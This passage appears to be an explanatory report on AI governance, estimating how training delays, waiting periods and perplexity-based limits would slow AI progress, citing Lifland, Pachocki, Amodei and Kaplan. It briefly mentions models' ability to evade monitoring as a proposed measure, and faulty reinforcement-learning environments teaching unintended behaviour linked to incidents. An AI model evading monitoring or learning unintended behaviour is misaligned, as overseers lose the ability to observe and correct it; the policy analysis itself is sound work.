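The model represents AI development as a feedback loop. Researchers develop better algorithms with help from AI systems and by running experiments on chips. Better algorithms and more chips produce stronger AI systems, which then do more of the research. Most of this loop continues if one pre-training run is delayed, because engineers can still test new methods in small runs, apply reinforcement learning to existing AI systems and use those systems to write code.

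The delayed run also benefits from what developers learn during the delay. At a growth rate of 13.5 times a year, six weeks of progress multiplies effective compute by about 1.35. A run that starts in January can therefore produce a better model than the same run would have produced in November, and later runs may hardly be delayed.

The same model gives much larger effects for a "waiting period", during which a company can't use a new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period as an experiment. Lifland estimates that applying it to every new model would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A period of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei suggests for legislation, would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months.

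A 14-day wait on every new model has several times the effect of a one-time six-week delay, because it slows the feedback loop repeatedly. These estimates are medians from very wide ranges, and the 60-to-90-day ones assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements. All of the estimates assume that AI does a large share of the research. If AI contributes less, a waiting period would achieve less.

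The estimate of two to three days applies to one late run with research continuing, so it doesn't show that a long pause would fail. A three-year cap would hold back every large run in that time. The estimate does show why the AI Futures Project wants to pause all AI research and development, not only large training runs. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Scher and colleagues also doubt that one country could achieve much alone. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause.

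### A limit on how well models predict text

A limit could also apply to what pre-training achieves, whatever amount of compute it takes. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity as a common measure of progress. It comes from the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens of a text it hasn't seen before:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *y*₍<ₜ₎)

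*N* is the number of tokens, and *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower values mean better predictions. With natural logarithms, a value of 0.7 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 50%.

Pachocki expects further major capabilities to appear as models reach values between 0.68 and 0.70. He proposes that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible condition for crossing them is having a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

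A perplexity limit would address the main weakness of a compute cap, which is that better algorithms can improve models without more compute. If a new algorithm let developers train a much better model with 10²⁴ FLOP, the model would still reach the perplexity limit. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers perplexity a much better basis for a limit than compute, because much of the recent acceleration appears to come from using compute more efficiently.

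Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He praised the measure as a research tool but saw three problems with using it as a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, gives the figures behind these problems.

Perplexity doesn't measure what models learn in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 predict text almost equally well, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's scale of overall capability. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 137, compared with 149 for o3. A perplexity limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

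Developers could also make a model's perplexity worse without making the model weaker. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any text containing that letter, but it could be arbitrarily capable.

Kaplan's third objection is that limiting only pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to teach models unintended behaviour. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and it has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

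Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under the limit, using data on 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He fitted an equation that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its perplexity before post-training and its release date. At a fixed perplexity, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. That is about 52% of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models improved overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%.

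By this estimate, a perplexity limit would at best halve the rate of progress, which is the half-speed case described earlier. Progress under a real limit could be faster than the estimate suggests, because companies would put more money and staff into reinforcement learning once they could no longer advance pre-training. It could also be slower, because some open-weight models learned from stronger models whose pre-training had improved, and a limit on every developer would eventually cut off that source. A strict cap on post-training, like the one in Scher and colleagues' agreement, would also block much of this progress.

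In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out a simpler obstacle to a shared limit. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000, the one that splits it into 1,000 tokens has a loss of 1.0 per token and the one that splits it into 1,400 has a loss of 0.71. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this, and Ivanov's comparison used a measure that doesn't depend on how a model splits text.

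Kaplan would keep perplexity but add measures of a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Even with those additions, companies could use the time under a limit to find better training methods, a point that *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) takes from Anthropic's reply. Once the limit was lifted, they could apply several years of research in their first large training run, and capabilities might then rise much faster than before the pause.
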